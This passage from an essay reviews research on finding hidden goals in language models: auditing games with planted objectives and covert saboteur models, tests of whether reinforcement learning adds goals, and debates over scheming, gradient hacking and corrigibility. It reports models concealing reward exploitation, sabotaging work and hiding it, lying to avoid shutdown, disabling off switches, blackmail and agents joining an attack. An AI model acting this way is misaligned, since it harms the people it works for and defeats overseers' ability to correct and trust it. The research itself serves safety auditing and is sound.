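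Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict and control the network. This is a good answer for XOR because it has only four possible inputs. But in a language model, a goal-free explanation and a goal-directed one could give the same predictions for every prompt in an experiment and different predictions for prompts that nobody tried. The researcher has to find an input for which the predictions differ, as with the red objects and doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes.

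### Planting a goal and looking for it

Researchers can measure the power of a search by planting a goal in a model and asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, in which four human teams examined a language model. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score answers during post-training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report that three of the four teams identified the goal.

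People can't play this game again once they know the answer, but AI investigators can, because each run starts from scratch. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator examined the same model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It succeeded in 13% of runs under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many investigators raised the success rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent runs would include a correct answer about 43% of the time, so either the investigators tended to fail for the same reasons or some correct answers were lost when the findings were combined. Anthropic had used this model while developing the investigator, so success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

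For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. Some behaviors were obvious, such as flattery, while others appeared only in particular contexts, such as loyalty to Russia in policy discussions. An AI investigator made 16 attempts to identify each model's behavior with each set of tools. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of plain text, raised this to 58.0%.

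The success rate depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest type of model, which had learned its behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest type, which had learned from examples and whose later training explicitly penalized confessions. Useful evidence didn't always lead to the right answer. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

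A later game included models with nothing planted in them. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to classify the five models and got all five right.

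The automated auditor's report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost among thousands of less serious problems. Even the human auditor missed one clue. When one saboteur was given the words "The next time I'm deployed," outside the assistant's turn, it continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors."

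The table shows how much each audit would lower a 10% probability that a model contains an inner agent if the audit found nothing, assuming that there are no false alarms and that real inner agents are as easy to find as the planted behaviors.

| Audit | Success | 10% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, hidden objective | 3 of 4 teams | 2.7% |
| One AI investigator, same objective | 13% | 8.8% |
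| Many AI investigators combined | 42% | 6.1% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, automated report only | 1 of 3 saboteurs | 6.9% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, with human auditor | 3 of 3 saboteurs | 0%, or 6.5% if the true power is 37% |

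The last row has two figures because three successes are too few to establish that a method always works. A method with 37% power would catch all three saboteurs about 5% of the time. These saboteurs also did not hide what they were doing, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to.

In *AuditBench*, the investigator knew that every model had a planted behavior and had to submit ten guesses, so it could never report that it had found nothing. Its success rate therefore measures how well it can identify a behavior that it knows is there. Only the game with benign models tested whether an investigator could tell if there was a behavior to find.

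### Are planted goals too easy to find?

The method used to plant a behavior can affect how easily tools detect it, even when models show it equally often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. They used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to look for signs of the quirks in the models' activations on unrelated text.

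With the oracle, an investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it. The rate was only 16.3% in "students", models of a different type that learned the quirk from the first models' outputs, and about 5% for some students. Quirks mixed into a normal stage of post-training were also hard to find. If a method detects what it is looking for 41.1% of the time, a failed search would lower a 10% probability that it is present to 6.1%. At a 5% detection rate, the probability would fall only to 9.5%.

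The most successful methods usually compared the altered model with the original. Researchers looking for an inner agent in a base model can't make that comparison, because there is no otherwise identical copy known to lack one. Szablewski and colleagues also expect behaviors that enter earlier in training to be harder to detect, so an inner agent that developed during prediction training might be harder to find than any of the quirks they studied.

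Planting a behavior can also damage the model, making the behavior harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) used a gentler method to retrain 80 small models that followed hidden decision rules. The original versions had lost some of their ability to chat, and their written reasoning no longer resembled the base model's. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the more its provisional predictions at intermediate layers tended to help identify its rule. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can look worse than it is when tested on a damaged control model.

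Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted behavior appears only when it should, that the model keeps its general abilities, and that its outputs and activations still look natural. They also propose averaging its parameters with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted.

A q of 1 keeps the full planted behavior, and a q of 0 removes it. Researchers looking for inner agents could test their method at several values between 0 and 1 to find the weakest planted goal it detects.

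A larger problem is that these audits mostly planted traits in an assistant character. In *AuditBench*, for example, the models played a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. An investigator who can discover PRISM-4's loyalties may still miss a goal that also shapes what the network writes in a weather report or as a medieval nun. A better control would reward a network for producing the same outcome through many unrelated characters, until the preference passed tests like the lamp experiment. Even then, researchers would have to check that they had planted a goal rather than a collection of habits.

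### What would make a null result persuasive

Suppose researchers plant network-level goals in 20 models, using several training methods, and leave 20 similar models clean. Investigators who don't know which are which catch 18 of the 20 planted goals and wrongly flag one clean model. They then apply the same procedure to the model of interest and find nothing. With a power of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, this result lowers a prior probability of 10% for an inner agent to about 1.2%.

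That figure depends on how closely real inner agents resemble the planted ones. If only half of them do, and the investigators would catch none of the rest, the power is 45% and the probability falls only to 6%. Adding another hundred models of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how well the method finds planted goals, but would not reduce this uncertainty. It would help more to plant goals by very different methods, including goals that the investigators' tools were not designed to find, and to combine tests that are likely to fail for different reasons. For example, the lamp experiment could detect a goal that no probe can read, and patching might reveal one that ordinary prompts rarely trigger.

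The researchers should choose the prompts, the threshold for a positive result and the planted goals before examining the target. They should also use controls about as large as the target, and report the weakest goal they could detect and the settings they tested. "We would probably have noticed a shift of three percentage points toward any of these 200 outcomes, in these 12 kinds of text" is a much more useful result than "the network showed no signs of agency".

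Even this result could not show that the network has no goals at all. It might have a goal that concerns something outside the list of outcomes, or one that affects its output only in an untested situation. The result also could not show that prediction training never produces inner agents, since another network might learn a different solution from the same data. It would no longer apply once developers trained the model further. Even a goal-agnostic network can be dangerous when it predicts a dangerous character.

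## Inner agency after heavy reinforcement learning

The prediction loss gives a network no reason to prefer one outcome over another, and much of the case for goal-agnostic predictors rests on this. But developers of AI agents go on to train their models by reinforcement on tasks such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. The model generates a whole attempt y in response to a prompt x, a checker returns a reward r, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training raises the expected reward,

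J(θ) = E[r(x, y)].

Reinforcement learning makes a token in the middle of an attempt more probable if attempts containing it tend to succeed, even if nobody in the pretraining data would have written it. It therefore selects outputs for their effects.

Systems trained with heavy reinforcement learning can be very goal-directed. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a test of their hacking skills. This behavior doesn't show whether a goal belongs to the network or to a character, or which stage of training produced it. If post-training mostly selects among abilities and characters that the base model already has, we can still learn a good deal about the final agent from tests on base models, and an inner agent already present could survive. If reinforcement builds new goal-directed machinery,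 finding no inner agent in the base model is much less reassuring.

### Post-training as selection

According to Marks and colleagues, some AI developers believe that models learn little that is fundamentally new in post-training. A base model can write excellent code but often writes mediocre code, because much of the code in its training data is mediocre. Post-training makes the excellent code more likely.

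In the strictest version of this view, post-training only changes the model's estimate of who is writing. If the base model gives some weight to each hypothesis h about the writer, training it to answer x with y changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × P(y | x, h).

Suppose the model gives 10% weight to a careful programmer and 90% to a careless one. The careful programmer would write a certain kind of well-tested code 60% of the time, and the careless one 10% of the time. After one example of such code, the careful programmer's weight is 40%, and after three it is 96%. The model has learned only which programmer to predict, and nothing new about programming. Marks and colleagues think this account is too strong, partly because the coin-flip bias appears outside the Assistant's turn.

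They find it more plausible that post-training adapts existing characters, since this is the easiest way to satisfy its objective. A base model can already simulate agents with many different goals, and post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses instead of growing a second set of limbs from scratch.

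This kind of selection could leave an inner agent in place as long as pursuing its goal reduced reward only slightly. A network with a preference for red lamps could still write good code, and reinforcement would weaken that preference only where pursuing lamps made attempts fail.

### What repeated sampling shows

If reinforcement only selects, a base model should be able to solve the same problems when it has enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. This invented example with two problems shows how pass@k can fall while ordinary accuracy rises:

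| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 99.9% |
| Reinforced | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics against versions trained directly with reinforcement learning. The reinforced models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had many attempts. On one benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reinforced version did. During one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

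A model with hundreds of attempts might guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it gave at least one sound solution. Models that learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, by contrast, did better than the base model at every number of attempts. This control shows that pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them.

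*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The original model failed them when it always chose the most likely token. When it sampled instead, it was right in 23.5% of single attempts and solved each problem within 64 attempts.

These findings are about abilities, but a goal is a tendency to use abilities toward some end. Suppose a base model writes an AI character that lies to avoid being shut down in one continuation out of 1,000, and after reinforcement it does so every time. This would not be a new ability as measured by pass@k, because 3,000 attempts with the base model would include at least one such continuation about 95% of the time. But the reinforced model has a stable tendency that the base model lacked. Evidence that a reinforced model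 inherited its planning ability is therefore much weaker evidence that it acquired no new goal.

### Features found only after post-training

If post-training built a new agent, the network might contain new representations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for them in Gemma 2 2B by comparing the base model with its post-trained chat version. They used a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. Each feature has a vector d_base for the base model and another, d_chat, for the chat model. The comparison uses the lengths of these vectors:

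Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)].

A value near ½ means both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests only the chat model has it.

Standard crosscoder training produced 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat model, but most were artifacts. This training penalizes long vectors, so it can shrink d_base to zero even when the base model weakly represents the concept. It can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. Minder and colleagues detected these errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They then used a training method that limits the number of active features without penalizing vector length, which mostly avoided the artifacts.

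Many of the remaining features concerned an assistant's behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or noticing a user's false statements. One responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" About 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate turns in a chat.

Marks and colleagues estimated that under 1% of the features in this study were specific to the chat model. That is evidence against the model having been rebuilt wholesale, but a small share of features can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ, added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions near the start of its responses. Adding the other half instead removed only 6%.

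The method also favors shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Removing this preference produced more apparent chat-only features but didn't increase the number of genuine ones, so the preference may not have hidden many. A more serious limitation is that the crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new circumstances. The study also concentrated on the middle layer of a small model.

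Reinforcement learning might create a network-level goal without adding new features. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction represents what the current character likes. Training could make it represent the same preference whichever character the model is playing, and counting new features would not detect that change.

### Abilities that reinforcement adds

Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training teaches new abilities. One study found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their original training data. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. But puzzle scores are hard to interpret. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a 25-million-parameter network, trained only on chess puzzles, that uses pattern-matching to outperform several chess-trained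 language models on beginners' puzzles.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, controlled what their models knew beforehand. The models first learned separate operations on strings. One operation might reverse a string and another might double each letter, so applying both to "cat" gives "ttaacc". Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply combinations they had not seen, including some with more operations than any in the reinforcement training. The skill carried over to a different task if the models already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* similarly attributes the success of reinforced models on unfamiliar problems to new combinations of familiar steps.

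Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce an inner agent by combining existing parts of a base model. The base model may already contain a model of the world, some ability to look ahead, and representations of what characters want. Reinforcement learning would only have to connect these so that the network always used them for the same goal.

The evidence from agents that use tools is less clear. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had some post-training. Given 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt, it solved 77 of 100 questions. It solved 81 after reinforcement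 learning on 200 training problems, and 73 when it instead learned to imitate expert solutions to the same problems.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement extended what the agent could do, but the reinforced model gained only five questions that the original model could not solve, and lost one that it could. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the reinforced model gained three and lost three. Moreover, if the original model could solve a question in 1% of attempts, it would fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. The difference between reinforcement and imitation is better supported, since the reinforced model could solve nine questions that the imitation-trained model could not, while the reverse was true of only one. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as a shift toward strategies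 the original model already had.

Developers can also combine reinforcement with a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, supplies a few worked solutions, and then reinforces what the model learned from them. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) uses specialized chess systems to teach a language model enough for reinforcement to work. The resulting models can have abilities the base model lacked, but reinforcement alone did not produce them.

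*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, suggests that both sides may be right. Reinforcement learning improves selection on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behavior near the limit of the base model's competence. Yue's and Yuan's results fit this account, but it needs an independent measure of "near the limit" to make predictions.

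### Goals from nothing and the scale of training

Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior even when training doesn't start from a predictive model. Marks and colleagues point to networks that began with random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without training on human games. They learned through self-play, in which a network plays both sides, almost at random at first, and training strengthens the choices that lead to wins. Like the Sokoban network, these networks had no demonstrator to imitate, so their agency can't be that of a simulated character.

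But a language model, unlike those networks, has many characters that training can adapt. Adapting one that already plans is probably much easier than building a planner from scratch. It is an open question how much reinforcement learning it takes before training does more than adapt existing characters.

Research on elicitation suggests one way to study inner agency after heavy reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can produce up to half of the improvement from fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* distinguishes existing abilities from newly taught ones by how much generalizable information the model learns in training. A few bits, sometimes from a single example, can bring out much of an existing ability.

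The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how much information rewards can add during reinforcement learning. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, and choosing one character out of 1,000 takes about ten bits. The rewards from 10,000 attempts therefore contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, which is plenty for choosing a character but not much for specifying a complicated new mechanism. A billion attempts raise the limit to 125 megabytes, which rules out very little. These figures cover only the rewards, and the text an agent receives from its tools adds more information.

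Much of the evidence for selection comes from models with a few billion parameters and short training runs, so it is weak evidence about the largest agents. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would let the trained models overtake their base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mainly brings out existing abilities, while sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

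Marks and colleagues are unsure whether networks will stop relying on characters, even if more post-training adds new machinery. Networks might do so if developers trained AI systems to do things no person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. But newer training data contain more text about earlier AI assistants, which gives each new model a more detailed assistant character to adapt and may make a separate agent less necessary.

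### Following a goal from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers could find out where a persistent goal comes from by repeating the same tests on saved copies of one model, from the base model through every stage of post-training to the final agent. Nguyen's coin experiment on OLMo was a small version of this, but it measured a bias that matched the Assistant's preferences. A fuller experiment would track preferences that unrelated characters share and the Assistant lacks, and include many checkpoints from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

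Later checkpoints may understand the tests better. In the lamp experiment, if the shift for the poet who wants a red lamp first appears at the same checkpoint as the shift for the poet who knows nothing about the lamp, the earlier null results may mean only that the model couldn't apply the rule. With 20 checkpoints and 200 possible outcomes, about 200 of the 4,000 tests would pass a 5% threshold by chance. Unlike a chance result, a real goal should persist at later checkpoints and reappear with a new set of characters.

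Even a clear starting point would not show where the goal came from, because reinforcement might have strengthened a preference too weak to detect in the base model. The experimenter could therefore train two base models from different random starting weights, then reinforce some copies of each on task set X and others on task set Y. The table gives invented shifts toward red, in percentage points, for characters who know nothing about the lamp.

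| Origin of the goal | Base 1, tasks X | Base 1, tasks Y | Base 2, tasks X | Base 2, tasks Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from base 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Created by reinforcement on X | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Weak in base 1, strengthened by X | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A real experiment would need several base models of each kind, since two could differ by chance. It should also include copies of the base models trained to predict the reinforced agents' successful attempts. If these copies acquired the same preference, training on the text would be enough to transmit it. If they didn't, the reward probably contributed something that imitation does not, as it did for Yuan and colleagues' string operations.

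Researchers could directly test whether an inner agent's goal survives post-training by planting a network-level goal in a base model and then giving the model ordinary post-training. If the planted shift fell from 10 points to 1 point during reinforcement learning, an inherited inner agent of that kind would be unlikely to matter much in the final system. If it stayed near 10, an inherited goal would be a real danger, so finding no such goal in the base model would be much more valuable. The experimenter should plant some goals that reduce the reward and others that don't, since reinforcement learning directly penalizes only the goals that reduce it.

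When a new preference appears, researchers could find the direction in the activations that controls it, then use Minder and colleagues' scaling test to look for that direction in earlier checkpoints. If the base model already used it to represent what characters want, reinforcement probably gave an existing representation a fixed value. If earlier checkpoints had nothing similar, reinforcement may have built a new representation. OLMo would be a practical place to start because its checkpoints are public, but testing the most heavily reinforced agents would require their developers' cooperation.

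## Why researchers disagree about the value of these experiments

Training several base models, planting goals in some of them and testing every checkpoint would use money and staff that could go to other safety research. Researchers who agree on most of the results so far still disagree about whether the experiments would be worthwhile. They disagree partly about facts, such as how likely prediction training is to produce an inner agent, but also about what a goal is and which danger to work on first.

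### A safety plan that depends on the answer

Porby wants the experiments because a particular safety plan fails if the predictor has goals. The plan, set out in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, is meant to make an AI system corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. Ordinary software with a working off switch would run the system and call on a predictor for whatever the software couldn't do. An ideal predictor would have no preference about the switch, but one with a goal might write code that disabled it.

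Porby doesn't expect to find such a goal. Porby thinks prediction training will almost certainly produce some learned optimization, but that a misaligned inner agent would have trouble surviving the training. If the agent's aims developed gradually, they would make some predictions worse before the agent was sophisticated enough to hide them, and training would correct them. If the agent appeared suddenly, it would need both a strategy for surviving and the ability to influence its own training from the start. Porby calls this an extremely small target, but adds that being wrong about it would matter. Many other plans rely on goal-agnostic predictors, so it would help to learn early if they don't work.

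Researchers disagree here about facts, and Porby suggests experiments that could change people's minds. One would try to demonstrate gradient hacking, in which an inner agent chooses outputs that cause training to preserve it. The demonstration could be at any scale, even in a contrived setting. Another would train an agent with rewards until it reliably pursues a goal, then train it only on prediction. If the goal soon disappeared in many kinds of network, there would be more reason to share Porby's optimism. If the goal persisted while the network became as accurate as an ordinary predictor, that would clearly show that prediction training can tolerate an inner agent.

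### How much danger comes from prediction training

*Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that prediction is the easiest inner alignment problem. If so, the expected danger is lower, but someone still has to check for it. Hubinger and colleagues also say that if we know only that a model learned by prediction, we can't safely do anything with it, because it might behave in any way at all on unfamiliar inputs. The first open problem they list is whether pretrained language models are better described as predictors or as agents.

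Hubinger and colleagues propose looking for signs of agency by asking models questions. For example, an experimenter could tell a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that used its influence to make prediction easier might name a very simple experiment. The experimenter would then repeat the question but say that people will ignore the answer. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a deceptive model could give innocent answers, so these questions might reveal early signs of deception but could not rule it out.

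Hubinger has since become less worried about pretraining. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he recalls the odds he gave in early 2024 for three possible causes of catastrophe: 5–10% for pretraining alone, 10–15% for reinforcement learning that selects misaligned characters, and 20–25% for large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. He has lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5% because much larger models still seem to be predictors. He still considers long-horizon reinforcement learning the most worrying, and wants researchers to create small examples of the problem to study now.

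These are personal judgments, but they show how someone could approve of the experiments and still give them low priority. Suppose the risk from pretraining is 3%, and a test would catch the problem in time to prevent the harm half the time. The test would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk. If the risk from long-horizon reinforcement is 22%, research that prevented only a tenth of it would remove 2.2 points. But if that research cost twice as much as the test, the test would remove more risk per dollar. Some of these tests are cheap. Nguyen's coin experiment needed only open models and 400 prompts, and the same prompts would work equally well on a heavily reinforced agent.

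Hubinger would have reason to reconsider if a shared preference appeared in base models and grew stronger with model size, or if goals found after reinforcement learning came from the base model. Porby would have less reason to study pure predictors if reinforcement learning regularly created new goals regardless of the base model.

Theory can also affect these estimates. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses a counting argument that training seems likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training for ulterior motives, because many goals would give it a reason to do so and only a few would lead it to behave well sincerely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that similar reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples.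 Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to most of the nearly 100 million other problems, yet networks do generalize.

Their reply is convincing against an argument based on a simple count of possible functions. But the failure of an argument for inner agents isn't evidence that there are none, so this failure makes direct experiments more useful.

Krueger's case for testing base models depends more on when models are tested than on how likely they are to be malign. A model that became malign during pretraining might eventually be able to recognize tests and behave well in them, so Krueger wants to catch it before then. Hubinger worries about the same problem but puts more hope in interpretability. He argues that a more capable model may be better at acting aligned in a test but isn't clearly better at not thinking about the test while it does so. If investigators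 could reliably find planted agents that passed every behavioral test, early testing would be less urgent. *AuditBench* provides only limited support for relying on interpretability, since its most successful tool did not examine activations.

### Whether current networks can show the dangerous kind of search

Small networks may be too simple to contain the powerful learned search that might be behind the worst failures. A commenter on *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* raised this doubt in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, and was skeptical that the techniques of the time could demonstrate such search. But the commenter still supported the experiments, because they would make it easier to classify the ways training can go wrong.

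Later results have resolved part of this doubt. The clearest example is the search that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in the Sokoban network. But that search is for ways to move boxes on a small board, and none of the language model experiments described above found an internal search that compares plans for influencing the world.

The remaining disagreement is about whether findings in small networks apply to large ones. To persuade a skeptic, researchers could plant searches in transformers of increasing size and show that they can still find them with the same method. Repeated failures in the larger networks would give supporters a good reason to do fewer experiments on small ones.

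### Whether there is a goal to find

Belrose and Pope also have a more basic objection: they think searching for inner goals misunderstands what goals are. They hold a view called goal reductionism, in which saying that an AI has a goal is a way of summarizing its behavior. The network has learned many habits that depend on context, and people may or may not find it useful to describe those habits as the pursuit of something. Belrose and Pope reject goal realism, which treats the goal as a more fundamental fact that explains the behavior, and think it leads only to "unfalsifiable speculation" about an inner actress with alien motives.

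Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system has an explicit objective and searches for plans that meet it. Even if N is enormous, Belrose and Pope expect it to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits. They see no reason why the classifier would score a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers especially well.

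This is a good reason not to infer a coherent goal from a search. Looking inside the system is still useful, because someone who found the classifier could predict that a larger N would produce strange plans, which someone who had only watched the system choose among ten sensible plans probably could not. A reductionist could also say that a goal is a mechanism inside a network rather than a pattern in its behavior.

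Experiments can test part of the dispute. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's argument that keeping goals separate from the machinery that achieves them is inefficient, because the system has to store information irrelevant to its current goal. This argument is plausible for a network with one task, but a predictor of many agents has to handle many goals to make accurate predictions. The networks of Kobayashi and colleagues and of Brinkmann and colleagues both learned something like a separate slot for the goal.

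Researchers also disagree about terms. One reader of *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* pointed out that "RL agent" can mean either a system trained by reinforcement or one that tries to maximize reward, and that a system trained by reinforcement doesn't necessarily try to maximize reward. Another questioned whether an agent that learns to raise its reward in later episodes counts as an inner alignment failure. If a training method scrambles the agent's parameters whenever it fails an episode, the agent that eventually survives would be one that tries to succeed in future episodes, which is what the method selects for. Hubinger agreed that one could blame the training objective, but thought the behavior was an important safety concern either way.

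His answer works for many of the experiments in this field. If unrelated characters all bias a coin toward the same outcome, developers should want to know, whether or not the bias counts as a goal. The definition matters more when someone claims to have shown that a network contains no agent.

A realist and a reductionist could move beyond definitions by assigning probabilities to what a network will do in new settings. The realist would base these predictions on an objective found in the network's activations, and the reductionist would use a summary of its past behavior. If the realist gave a probability of 0.8 to what actually happened in each of ten independent settings and the reductionist gave 0.5, the evidence would favor the realist by (0.8/0.5)¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. The reductionist would then have a reason to take inner objectives seriously. If behavioral summaries usually predicted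 better, the realist should lose interest in finding such objectives.

### Whether the source of harmful behavior matters

One objection is that the victim of a cyberattack has little reason to care whether the network or one of its characters wanted the attack. Porby raises a similar objection in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. A predictor and an agent trained by reinforcement could both write instructions that look harmless but lead to catastrophe if someone follows them, so the benefit of using the predictor isn't obvious. Belrose and Pope likewise hold that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to face is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice.

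*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains how characters could become more dangerous even if the network itself has no goal. Hubinger imagines that training can select among four characters. Two are AIs of modest ability based on fiction, one aligned and one misaligned, and the other two are an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence, based on the network's prediction of how real ones would behave. A weak network plays a superintelligence badly, so reinforcement favors the fictional AIs. As the network improves, the superintelligent characters succeed more often and reinforcement begins to favor them. The misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims much better than the blackmailing AIs seen in tests.

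Porby answers that the source of the harm affects both how likely it is and how easily people can detect it. A single mistake by users should rarely lead a goal-agnostic predictor to produce a catastrophic plan. Disguising its activations would also serve no goal of the predictor's, so people could in principle use interpretability tools to find the hidden purpose of instructions that look harmless. This advantage applies only if the predictor is goal-agnostic, which the experiments are supposed to check.

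Knowing the source may also help predict untested behavior. In a list of recommended research directions, Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements of alignment focus on relatively surface-level properties. It considers these measurements sufficient for current chatbots, but expects future systems to work in more varied and sometimes high-stakes settings. *On the functional self of LLMs*, a research agenda, suggests looking for persistent goals, such as avoiding shutdown, so that developers can address them before releasing a model. According to the agenda, this probably won't work for superintelligence but may buy time. When Anthropic announced the persona selection model in 2026, it asked whether post-training gives AIs agency independent of their characters, and invited research on the question.

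The disagreement is mainly about priorities. Developers can restrict a model's access to dangerous tools without knowing whose goal it might pursue, and they should not wait for philosophers or interpretability researchers before doing so. But researchers could test whether knowing the source of a harmful goal leads to better repairs. They could plant harmful goals in a set of models, some in a single character and others across many characters, and have two teams try to remove them, telling only one team which kind of goal each model had. If the informed team's repairs worked no better than the other team's when the models played new characters, critics of these experiments would have a strong case for studying harmful behavior directly.

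### Whether the research helps people build agents

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* opens with a note that some of its examples are weak partly because Porby removed information that might be mildly hazardous. The note doesn't specify the hazard, but one obvious concern is that someone who knows where a predictor represents goals, and how to change them, already has much of what it takes to build an agent.

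Kobayashi and colleagues used such knowledge to improve reinforcement learning. Porby's own proposals include finding out which network designs develop richer internal optimization and how much reinforcement makes them pursue goals. The answers could help a safety researcher avoid those designs or help a developer choose them.

A commenter on Porby's post argued that people will turn predictors into agents anyway, because agents can break problems into parts and work without a person directing every step. The commenter also thought that agents built around predictors would be easier to align. Someone replied that methods for building aligned agents could usually produce misaligned ones too, so the danger is hardly specific to this research. That is a good argument against singling it out, but it doesn't show that every experiment is safe to publish.

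The risk of publishing an experiment depends on what it produces. A coin test measures a bias without showing how to create a more capable agent, so there is little reason to keep it secret. A controller that makes a predictor pursue new combinations of goals is more useful to developers. The risk would be much greater if controllers found in small predictors let developers train large agents with far less reinforcement. If ordinary reinforcement still worked better at scale, publishing the controllers would add little to what developers can already do.
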